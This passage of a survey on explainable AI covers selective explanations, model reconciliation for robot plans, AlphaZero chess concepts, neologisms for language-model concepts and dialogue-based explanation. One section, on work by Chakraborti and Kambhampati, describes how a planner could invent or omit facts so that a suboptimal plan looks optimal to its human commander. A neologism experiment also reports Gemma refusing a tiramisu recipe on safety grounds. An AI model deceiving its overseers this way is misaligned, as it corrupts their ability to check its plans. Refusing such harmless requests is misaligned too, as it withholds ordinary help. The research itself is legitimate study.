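- If the display keeps all four colours and underlines the three words of praise, she loses nothing. But the page is now busier than before, and the surname still competes for her attention.

A user who sees only the first version would expect the classifier to give the same answer if the review named a different actor, and she could be wrong. Hiding words resembles the misleading explanation in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment. Here, LIME does give weight to the words shown, but the user may get a similarly false impression of what the classifier ignores.

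The experiments tested only greying out. Lai and colleagues recommend keeping everything and adding highlights when faithfulness is critical, as in debugging. They say that selection is meant to avoid overwhelming readers, not to deceive them, and that people should control what they see. A button that restores the full list would be a simple way to provide that control, but users would have to suspect that something was missing before pressing it.

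### Explaining what the user does not share

The opposite approach is to leave out what the user already accepts. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues) starts from the idea that people ask a household robot for an explanation when it surprises them. A survey in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) supports this. Participants read about six household tasks in which a robot did something unexpected. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by about 3.3.

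If a robot's action surprises the user, the robot must have used some fact or rule that she doesn't know or doesn't accept. Spillner and colleagues call this the uncommon ground. In their example, a robot puts a birthday cake on the patio because the cake has to stay cool, it is too big for the fridge, and it is cold outside. The owner expected to find the cake in the hallway and asks why it is on the patio.

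The robot could give the last step in its reasoning, that it needed an alternative to the fridge, or its most specific rule, that such big things don't fit in the fridge. But this owner already knows both of these, and she doesn't know that the patio is colder than the hallway.

To work this out, the robot keeps four kinds of information. The situational context contains facts about the present, and the ontological context contains general rules, including social customs. The user context describes the person, and the discourse context records earlier exchanges with her. The last two provide evidence that she shares particular facts and rules, which the researchers show as stars:

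| What the robot used | Evidence that the owner shares it | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| The cake is for later | She told the robot | 3 |
| The kitchen is warm | She has been in the kitchen | 2 |
| Food that doesn't fit in the fridge can go elsewhere | The robot did this before and she didn't object | 1 |
| The patio is cold | None | 0 |

The robot gives the item with the least support as its explanation, so it tells her that the patio is cold. She can accept the explanation or correct the robot. If she thinks cakes don't belong outdoors, for example, she can change the robot's rule to match, and the robot will have her view next time.

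The proposal is appealing, but Spillner and colleagues ran no study and only describe how one might evaluate it with users. They also point out that several items may have no support, that there may be more than one disagreement, and that people change their minds. The one-star evidence seems particularly weak, since someone who didn't object to where the robot put her food may not have noticed.

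The method also assumes that the robot reasons from explicit facts and rules. The researchers think the framework might extend to machine learning, but a deep network has no explicit facts and rules, so another method would have to supply them. If it supplied feature weights instead, the rule for selecting reasons would resemble Lai and colleagues' abnormality goal, which they did not test. In the review of the Sarah Waters series, this rule would select "Hawes" and leave out the words of praise.

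Selecting the words that would most surprise a user may pick out LIME's errors along with the classifier's. LIME only approximates the classifier, and a word it highlights by mistake is likely to look odd to the user. The robot avoids this problem because it can look up which facts it used.

### A test of explaining the difference

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea on 628 people. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, and a simulated AI, right 71.4% of the time, suggested one. Ordinary explanations listed everything in favour of the AI's suggestion. Contrastive explanations covered only the differences between that suggestion and the exercise most people were predicted to choose.

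Write g(x, y) for the list of scores that describe how well exercise y suits person x in each respect, and w for the importance that an expert gives to each. The differences are

Δ = w ∘ g(x, AI's choice) − w ∘ g(x, predicted human choice),

where ∘ means multiplying the two lists item by item. In one case, a 62-year-old woman wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates, while most people would choose resistance training. Suppose the weighted scores for muscle, flexibility and preference are 1, 3 and 2 for pilates and 2, 0 and 2 for resistance training. Then Δ is −1, +3 and 0. The explanation concedes that resistance training is better for muscle, stresses that pilates is better for flexibility, and omits her preferences because both exercises suit them equally well.

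Participants made five choices without help before working with the AI and five more afterwards. After adjustment for earlier scores, participants got 47% of the later choices right if they had seen contrastive explanations, 39% if they had seen ordinary ones and 32% if they had never had the AI's help. The difference in scores between the two explanation groups was statistically significant. Contrastive explanations did not change how well people did while they were using the AI, and over-reliance was 58% with both kinds. But whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was wrong too, so people had little chance to notice a better answer.

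It is less clear that predicting people's beliefs caused the improvement. When the explanation compared the AI's suggestion with a randomly chosen exercise, participants scored 41%, not significantly below 47%. Part of the benefit may have come from seeing any comparison, or from reading a shorter explanation. The system also predicted the choice of an average person, and people's choices varied widely. Buçinca and colleagues think a model of each individual might help more.

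### When each rule is appropriate

The relevance rule suits users who know the task well and want help with a decision, like the people judging film reviews. Their sense of what matters is good enough to filter out much of the classifier's bad evidence. The same filter would harm users who were mistaken about the task, because it would remove the reasons that could correct them.

The uncommon-ground rule is better for someone who is surprised by a system or wants to learn from it. Someone debugging a system also needs unexpected reasons, since they may reveal a fault. If the aim is to learn about the world, the surprising reason has to be correct as well as new. Lai and colleagues note that this may require more sophisticated methods than theirs.

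Selecting reasons by changeability suits people who want a different outcome, but using this criterion alone can hide a reason they cannot change, such as the flagged postcode in the loan example.

People's preferences alone don't determine which kind of explanation to give. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked members of the public to rate six styles of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan. Contrastive explanations were not generally the easiest to understand or the most popular, and the ratings depended on the person and the situation. Participants were reacting to written scenarios, so their ratings don't show which style would have helped people most.

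Some explanations should not vary between users. Spillner and colleagues give medicine and law as areas where an explanation may have to be complete, or the same for everyone. If a bank refused two applicants under the same rule but gave them different reasons, they might be unable to tell that it had treated them alike. The bank could instead give both the full list of reasons and use a model of each applicant only to decide which reason to put first.

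## Model reconciliation: explaining a plan by correcting the user's model of the task

A user may find a system's decision odd because she is wrong about the task. She then needs a correction more than a list of reasons, and model reconciliation works out which of her beliefs to correct. The method comes from automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticized earlier planners for explaining their plans in a "soliloquy", using only their own model of the task.

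Spillner and colleagues' household robot also looks for a fact that its owner doesn't already believe. Model reconciliation adds a test of whether the explanation is sufficient. After the correction, the robot's plan must be the best one according to the user's model as well as the robot's.

### Two models of one task

A planning model lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the robot can do it, and effects. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, or infinity if the plan fails. The optimal plan is the working plan with the lowest cost.

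The framework uses two such models. One is the robot's, and the other is the robot's estimate of what the user thinks that model contains. The robot's plan π is optimal in its own model, but the user's may allow something cheaper. An explanation is a set of changes that turns the user's model into an updated model M, and it is complete if

C(π, M) = C*(M),

where C(π, M) is the cost of the robot's plan in the updated model and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan there.

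Chakraborti and colleagues' example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this asks Fetch to carry a block somewhere. Suppose the best plan is the one with the fewest actions. She expects three actions (pick up, move, put down), but Fetch plans four (pick up, tuck, move, put down). Telling her that moving requires a tucked arm removes the surprise, because her plan no longer works and Fetch's is the shortest one that does.

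This is a minimally complete explanation, the smallest set of changes that makes the plan optimal in the user's model. It leaves two of her mistakes in place, and correcting only one of them later can make the plan look wrong again. If she learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still thinks that tucking leaves the torso up, she will expect Fetch to tuck and then crouch. A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this. It is the smallest set of changes that keeps the plan optimal whichever of the remaining differences she discovers.

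| What the user has learned | Cheapest plan in her model | Cost | Fetch's plan in her model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | 3 | Works, but costs 4 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | Optimal |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | 5 | Fails |
| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | 4 | Optimal, but tied |

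The last row is the minimally monotonic explanation. The tie satisfies the definition, but the user could still reasonably ask why Fetch tucks its arm when crouching would cost the same.

### Searching through possible models

To find these explanations, a program writes each model as a list of statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". The search for a minimally complete explanation starts from the user's model and tries single changes, then pairs, and so on. Every change must bring her model closer to the robot's. For each changed model, the program finds an optimal plan, and it stops when the robot's plan is optimal in that model. It first tries changes to actions that appear in the robot's plan or the plan the user would expect.

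In the Fetch example, only one of the three changes works on its own. If the user hears only that moving requires a lowered torso, Fetch's plan seems to fail. If she hears only that tucking lowers the torso, her three-action plan still looks best.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model and moves towards the user's. It looks for the largest set of differences that the robot can safely leave unmentioned. If leaving out one set makes the plan look wrong, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. In tests with ten differences, which give 1,024 possible models, it examined only 32 to 128 of them.

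How much this shortens an explanation depends on the task. In one standard set of planning problems, the user needed only one or two of the ten corrections, but in another they needed at least four of the five. The search can also be slow. For block-stacking problems, finding a minimally complete explanation took 2 to 19 seconds when the models had three differences, and from 48 seconds to almost two hours when they had ten. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that the general problem is at least as hard as any in NP, a class that includes many difficult search problems. A faster version of the search replaces the full check for optimality with simpler tests, but its explanations may be incomplete. In two problems, it returned three corrections when a complete explanation needed five.

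### What people do with corrections

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the framework on people in a later paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the test scenario, a robot inside a disaster-damaged building has current information about where rubble has blocked the way and where new paths have opened, while its commander outside has only the original map.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes each by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve had only to show that each route would work and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can therefore give minimally complete explanations, but they seem to do so only when they have a reason to be brief. The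 study can't show that people naturally explain a plan by correcting someone's model, because the instructions told them to mark the map. Many also added written comments, and some compared the route's cost with that of the alternatives.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They judged whether each of the robot's routes was the best or merely workable, and could give up a few points for an explanation. Those who asked for one usually judged correctly, and most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. A majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

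Someone who simply trusted the robot would also have called its routes the best. Better evidence comes from a few maps where some participants received corrections showing only that the route would work. They generally judged those routes correctly too. But every participant could ask for explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations improved people's judgement.

According to the theory, people should want an explanation exactly when their own map shows a better route. But when their map did show a better route, about 40% of the time they didn't ask for one, and when it didn't, they still asked about a third of the time. The theory assumes that users can find the best plan as well as the planner can, and these people probably couldn't.

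For such users, correcting the model may not be enough. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead turns a user's question about an alternative into an extra constraint on the planning problem. Someone who asked why Fetch couldn't leave out the tuck, for example, would learn that no such plan exists. Users may also care which correction they get. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) report that people preferred corrections about an action's effects to others that were equivalent in theory.

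A robot can also avoid explaining itself by doing what the user expects, but this can make its route less efficient. In an earlier version of the study with people, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) found that the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. The routes that people expected needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

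### When the robot is unsure what the user believes

So far we have assumed that the robot knows exactly what the user believes. That is plausible for a rescue team that starts with a shared blueprint, but *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic for robots that assist people, who can't be expected to write out everything they believe.

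*Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) shows that an explanation may fail if the explainer is wrong about what the listener believes or how he will revise those beliefs. It defines a statement as explaining something to a listener if, after accepting the statement, he believes the thing and his beliefs are still consistent. In the paper's example, Mary wants to explain a wet floor to her two housemates. Bob knows about the hole in the roof but slept through the rain, so she tells him that it rained. Tom saw the rain but has been away, so she tells him about the hole.

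Sreedharan and colleagues handle uncertainty about the user's model by looking for a conformant explanation, which works for every model the user might have. If the robot is unsure about k of the user's beliefs, there are 2^k such models. The program avoids checking them all by building two extreme ones. The easiest model settles every uncertain belief in the way that makes the task easiest, and the hardest does the opposite. A plan that works in the hardest model works in all of them, and if no other plan is better in the easiest model, none is better in any of the rest. With 16 possible models, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for searching each model separately.

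Suppose it is unclear whether Fetch's user has already heard that moving requires a lowered torso. Mentioning just the tucked arm works only if she hasn't. Adding that tucking the arm lowers the torso makes the explanation work either way.

Conformant explanations can include things the user already knows. The robot can avoid this by asking questions first, such as whether she knows that a path has collapsed. In Sreedharan and colleagues' tests, asking reduced the number of corrections in 17 of 30 problems. But the total number of questions and corrections rose in 19 problems and fell in only 4.

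The robot could also accept an explanation that will probably work. Sreedharan and colleagues define an explanation's robustness as the total probability of the user models in which it succeeds. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) also represents the user's beliefs by a probability distribution. Both approaches need a way to estimate these probabilities. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) rejects user models for its own setting because they would rest on "an unverifiable estimate". As a general objection, this seems too strong, since a robot can at least check whether the user is surprised when its model predicts that she will be.

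### Learning which explanations work

Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, predict surprise directly, without writing down what the user believes. They show people a robot's behaviour along with some messages about its task, and ask which steps seem inexplicable. A decision tree learns to predict the answers. The program then chooses the set of messages, m, that minimises

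cost(m) + α Σ (1 − L(step, m)),

where L is 1 if the tree predicts that the step will make sense to someone who has read those messages, and 0 if not. The number α sets how much one puzzling step matters compared with the cost of the messages. If each message costs 1 and α is 3, one message that explains one puzzling step lowers the total from 3 to 1.

The researchers tested this with a simulated warehouse robot that had to take a fragile box to an inspection station before delivering it. They recruited 45 people online and excluded seven who found nothing odd in the first run. The decision tree scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of training. It predicted that people needed to be told only that fragile boxes require inspection at the station, because they would work out for themselves that this box was fragile. That explanation is shorter than the minimally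 complete one, which does not account for such guesses.

The score shows that people with similar knowledge react similarly enough for a program to learn from them. But the researchers had given everyone the same background instructions, and they did not test the chosen message on new people. The method also learns one set of reactions for everybody, much as Bayesian Teaching usually simulates a single learner. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest learning a separate model for each type of user, though the system would then have to work out each new user's type.

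### Learned policies and deep networks

The warehouse robot moved on a small grid and followed a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Even on this small grid, the researchers explained only behaviour that people had watched, because explaining a whole policy means justifying actions in situations that may never arise.

Model reconciliation is harder with a deep network, which has no list of preconditions and costs to compare with the user's. Sreedharan and colleagues propose first translating the system's model into an interpretable one. They describe LIME as a special case in which the user starts with an empty model. The corrections given to the user can be only as faithful to the network as the translation is.

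Recent systems use language models to help with reconciliation, but they still rely on explicit descriptions of the robot's model. In the 2026 assistive-robotics system, a language model uses the user's question and the robot's records to predict how the user's model of the world differs from the robot's. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) allows for errors in both the robot's model and the person's, so a conversation can correct either. Both approaches could make the framework easier to use with people, but neither explains the computation inside a deep network.

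### Corrections that are false

The search for an explanation accepts only changes that bring the user's model closer to the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues warned in 2017 that without this rule, a planner could choose explanations it "knows are not true" and so deceive the user.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, give an example in which a robot takes a roundabout route to photograph a swimming pool. The true explanation needs two corrections, because rubble blocks the way in two places. A single false one would also satisfy the commander:

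- In a lie of omission, the robot denies something in its own model, for example by saying that there is no door between the engine room and the pool.
- In a lie of commission, it invents something, for example by saying that rubble blocks the door.

The framework prefers the shortest explanation, so without the rule about truth it would prefer either kind of lie. Finding a lie of commission can take more computing, because the program has to search through invented models as well as true corrections. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also point out that if the program only has to make a plan look optimal to the user, it can justify one that is bad according to the robot's own model.

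Truthful explanations can also leave people with false beliefs. In the pool example, the commander later notices that a wall has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't go through the gap. Rubble blocked that way too, but the robot hadn't mentioned it because the first explanation didn't need it.

*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) reports an online survey of 147 people's opinions of such lies in imagined rescue scenarios. Some participants judged lies that they or a robot would tell a human teammate, and others judged lies that they would tell a robot. In one scenario, falsely saying that a door was blocked explained a complicated route more quickly than the truth. About 60% approved of this lie when the listener was a robot. When participants were told that the teammate would probably find out, approval remained only for lies told to robots. Across all scenarios,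 opinions tended to divide into two camps, for and against.

These answers are about imagined lies, but researchers at the MIT Media Lab have measured how deceptive AI explanations change beliefs. Chakraborti and Kambhampati are wary of deception, even when it helps a team. They compare it to doctors lying to patients for the patients' own good, a practice that has lost support partly because it erodes trust. They conclude that designers should either leave out such behaviour or get people's consent first. They also note that their examples came from slightly modified versions of algorithms that Chakraborti had developed with good intentions.

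Survey participants also judged an explanation that was true but had played no part in choosing the route, namely that two parts of the building were not connected. Only 15% objected to giving it to a human teammate, and more than half approved. It could help the teammate understand why the route was good, but it would not be a faithful account of how the explainer chose it. Model reconciliation has the same limitation, because it justifies a plan with facts about the task and does not describe how the plan was chosen. This matters less for a planner guaranteed to find an optimal plan. A deep network might choose the same route for some other reason, which a true correction to the user's map would not reveal.

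## AlphaZero's chess concepts: teaching experts what they do not already know

Model reconciliation corrects people with statements they can already understand, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". But a network that outperforms everyone may use ideas that nobody has put into words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. The researchers had to discover the concepts rather than choose them in advance, as people do for a concept bottleneck model.

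AlphaZero shares some ideas with people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could predict many familiar concepts from the network's activations, although it had never seen a human game. The overlap may shrink in the deeper layers, where the strongest play comes from. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another grandmaster-level network. They could read human concepts from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%.

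### Finding a concept

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries out moves and replies until it settles on one line of play. Write z_t⁺ for the network's activations at step t of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ for its activations at the same step of a line that the search rated lower. A concept is a direction in the space of activations, given by a list of weights v that solves

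minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t up to T,

where T is the length of the line and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes. Minimising this sum sets most weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple. As written, a list of zeros would satisfy every condition, so a working version has to demand some margin.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, 3 and 1 in the preferred line and 1 and 2 in the inferior one, and the required margin is 1. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is v = (0.5, 0), which scores the preferred line 1.5 and the inferior line 0.5.

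Many choices of v can separate a single pair of lines, and some of them are meaningless. Schut and colleagues therefore added inferior lines that branch off from the preferred one at later moves, and required v to separate the preferred line from all of them. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale of playing strength, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the other.

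### The two filters

The search produced many directions that were useless or already familiar. The first filter kept only concepts that another player could learn. For each concept, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where v also separates AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one. They then chose a student, the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of these positions. The measure of agreement is

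overlap = (1/N) Σ 1[student's top move = teacher's top move],

where N is the number of test positions and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The student trained on some of the prototypes by minimising

Σ KL(π_t(x), π_s(x)),

the total difference between the teacher's move probabilities, π_t, and its own, π_s. The researchers then measured the overlap on prototypes it had not seen. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

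For comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved much less. But the students who trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so some of what they learned was probably general chess skill rather than one particular concept.

The second filter kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They called the human directions h_i and AlphaZero's a_i, and scored a concept's novelty as

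min ‖v − Σ β_i h_i‖² − min ‖v − Σ γ_i a_i‖².

Each term is the error left after rebuilding v from one set of directions, using the best-fitting weights β_i or γ_i. If the human directions leave an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the novelty score is 0.2. A concept passed only if its score was positive however many directions the researchers used. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived both filters.

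The method's closest thing to a user model is the novelty score, which represents human chess as a whole. Nobody asked the four players what they already knew, and each got a different set of concepts only so that the study could cover more of them. The score also measures what grandmasters have played, which is not quite what they know. A familiar idea could pass the filter if players rarely get the chance to use it or usually don't notice when they can.

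Like the simulated learner in Bayesian Teaching, the learner in the first filter is a network with the same design as the one it learns from, so it may easily learn concepts that a person would find obscure.

### Four grandmasters

All four players had won a world championship of some kind. The study had three phases:

1. Each player tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
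2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They did not name or describe the concepts or say which puzzles belonged together, so the explanation consisted only of positions and moves. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

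| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, apparently because it divides both scores by 16. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because any whole-number changes that fit these results would have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is still statistically significant.

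The grandmaster study had no control group. No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions in the second phase, although the student networks had a comparison with random positions. The gain could therefore come partly from easier puzzles in the third phase, or from learning that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but argue that players this strong routinely look for unobvious moves and so are harder to prime, which is plausible but untested. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

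### A bishop move that wasn't natural

In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, which develops the piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, which provokes Black into attacking it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, so White seems only to have given Black a free pawn move.

That pawn move weakens the squares around Black's king. A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and then continues developing pieces. The sacrifice works only because White induced the small change of a pawn on h6 several moves earlier; without it, White would be lost rather than better. Players know how to provoke a weakness, and they sometimes sacrifice a queen, but usually for an immediate gain rather than a long-term one like this.

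A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice on the side of the board where its own king stands. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the plan "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before seeing AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards.

### Did they learn the concept?

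A player can find AlphaZero's move without understanding it. The researchers asked players to write down their thinking, and the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), counted a right move with the wrong reasoning as incorrect. This rules out some lucky guesses but requires someone to judge the reasoning.

A chess blogger raises a different objection in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. Grandmasters may already know the idea behind a move like the bishop's but miss the move because they can't calculate as far ahead as the program. If so, the lines they saw in the second phase showed them where to calculate. The two filters can't distinguish unfamiliar ideas from weaker calculation, because games by players who calculate less well would also differ from AlphaZero's.

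It is also unclear what the players would have grasped. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element in the two puzzles is hard to see. They related the concept to known ones and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces, which could describe many chess plans. The lines shown to the players were faithful, since they came from AlphaZero's own search, but the claim that one concept unites them is less secure. The conditions on v show that this direction distinguishes good lines from inferior ones, but they don't by themselves show that AlphaZero chooses the good lines because of it.

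A stricter test would require players to recognise the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that models tutor their users in conversation, and suggests testing whether a person can predict a concept's value in new positions. A player who had only become more suspicious of natural moves should fail this test.

Words might make the common idea easier to state. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) score a written explanation of a chess move by how well the patterns it names generalise to new positions. Leading language models did poorly when asked directly for explanations, often describing surface details of the board. Press and Golubev's method, which has the same models look for properties that appear after one move but not after another, nearly tripled the average score. But the score measures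 only whether a pattern generalises, and the engine may not have relied on that pattern.

### New words for a model's concepts

World champions may be unusually good at learning from examples without verbal explanation. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will generally need new words, or neologisms, for the concepts machines use, because familiar words can mislead. For example, researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive, and people may assume from the name that it matches their own idea of sentiment. A new word would remind them that the two may not match.

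One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words could convey any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think it would be too cumbersome, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. Their reply shows only that new words are convenient, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. They also say that new words do not solve the problem of making explanations faithful.

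To create a neologism, they add a word to a language model's vocabulary and freeze everything else. They then train only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that the model reads in place of the word:

minimise over E_w the average of L(x, y_c, y_r).

Here E_w is the embedding, x is a prompt containing the new word, y_c is a reply that shows the concept and y_r is one that doesn't. The penalty L falls as the model comes to favour y_c. The model processes prompts without the new word exactly as before.

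In one experiment, the language model Gemma scored its own replies, and the researchers trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for replies that were "extremely" this word, Gemma wrote replies that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average. With "extremely not", the average was 3.2, and Gemma refused a request for a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. The gap is modest, but the experiment showed that Gemma gives refusals low scores.

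In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked whether a model could explain such a word. They trained words for seven concepts in a small version of Gemma 3, using 2,100 examples for each. They questioned Gemma about each word and had a stronger model condense the answers into a description. They then replaced the word in the prompt with the description and measured how far Gemma's behaviour moved from its default (0%) towards that of the training examples (100%), a test they call plug-in evaluation. They did the same with single-word synonyms that Gemma supplied.

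| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked surprisingly well, given that Gemma had never been given a description of any of these words. But a description can work without being accurate. The one for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, which would produce wrong answers whatever the new word meant. The stronger model may also have inferred some descriptions from the style of Gemma's answers rather than from the information they gave about the word.

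Some synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, worked on models but would baffle a person. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word, its list included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* that a model occasionally invents words of its own when asked what a neologism means.

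Most of these concepts were ordinary human ones, so the results were easy to check, but the harder case remained largely untested. One exception was a word for replies to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. With the new word in the prompt, 66.7% of Gemma's replies met this standard, compared with 28.1% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Gemma could process the new words in its input but not generate them, because Hewitt and colleagues had trained only the input side. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains the output side as well.

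Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description changes a model's behaviour. The description "lack" passes that test, but a person learns almost nothing from it. The chess study tested people, but did not describe the concepts to them in words. Researchers could combine the two approaches by teaching people a neologism from examples and a description, then asking them to predict which new replies the model would produce for it.

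## Explanation in dialogue: systems that update a model of the user

In a dialogue, a system can use each question and answer to update its model of the user before choosing what to explain next. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, by contrast, could not ask questions, and their mistakes did not affect which positions they saw next.

Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) built an early system of this kind, *CX-ToM*, to explain programs that recognise images. The name is short for "counterfactual explanations with theory-of-mind", theory of mind being the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes. They tested two versions, a game and a question-and-answer session about an image classifier, but only the game represents in any detail what the user has understood.

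### A game with a blurred photograph

The user sees a blurred photograph and must decide whether the person in it is running or walking. The program has a sharp copy and has already located the body parts in it. If she asks where the left leg is, the program unblurs a small circle around the leg, records that she has seen the leg, and uses that record to choose what to reveal when she asks about the arms.

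Afterwards she sees sharp photographs of other people and predicts which body parts the program will detect in each. The system keeps three diagrams, in which points stand for objects and body parts and links for their positions relative to each other:

- The machine's reading of the photograph.
- The machine's estimate of what the user has made out, which it updates during the dialogue.
- The user's idea of what the machine detects, which the system infers from her predictions.

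Two scores measure how well the user predicts what the machine will detect, though both are named for trust. If the machine detects eight of ten parts and she expected it to detect six of those eight, her "justified positive trust" is 6/8. If she also expected it to miss one of the two parts it missed, her "justified negative trust" is 1/2.

The program learned what to reveal by playing with about 2,400 online workers. The researchers then divided 120 people into three groups: one had the dialogue, one saw only the machine's answers, and one saw the answers with saliency maps. The dialogue group predicted the machine's behavior significantly better than the other two, and the group with saliency maps did no better than the group that saw only the answers.

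This doesn't show that the user model caused the improvement. The dialogue also showed people how the machine found each body part, whether from its appearance, from its smaller parts or from the body around it. A fairer test would keep the dialogue but have the system choose what to reveal without a user model.

### Fault-lines

The other version of CX-ToM explains an image classifier with fault-lines. A fault-line is the smallest set of concepts to add to or remove from an image to change the network's label to a particular alternative. Adding stripes changes "dog" to "thylacine", an extinct marsupial. Adding wool and removing the beard and horns changes "goat" to "sheep".

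To find the concepts, the program uses Grad-CAM to pick out influential patches of the training images, then groups similar patches. It measures how much each group affects each label, and looks for the changes that minimise

α max{g_old − g_new, −τ} + β × (concepts removed) + λ × (concepts added).

Here g_old and g_new are the network's scores for the original and alternative labels after the change, τ is the lead the alternative label needs, and α, β and λ set how much each part counts. Suppose "goat" starts at 6, "sheep" at 4, and τ is 1. The first part keeps falling until "sheep" leads by 1, after which any further change only adds to the loss.

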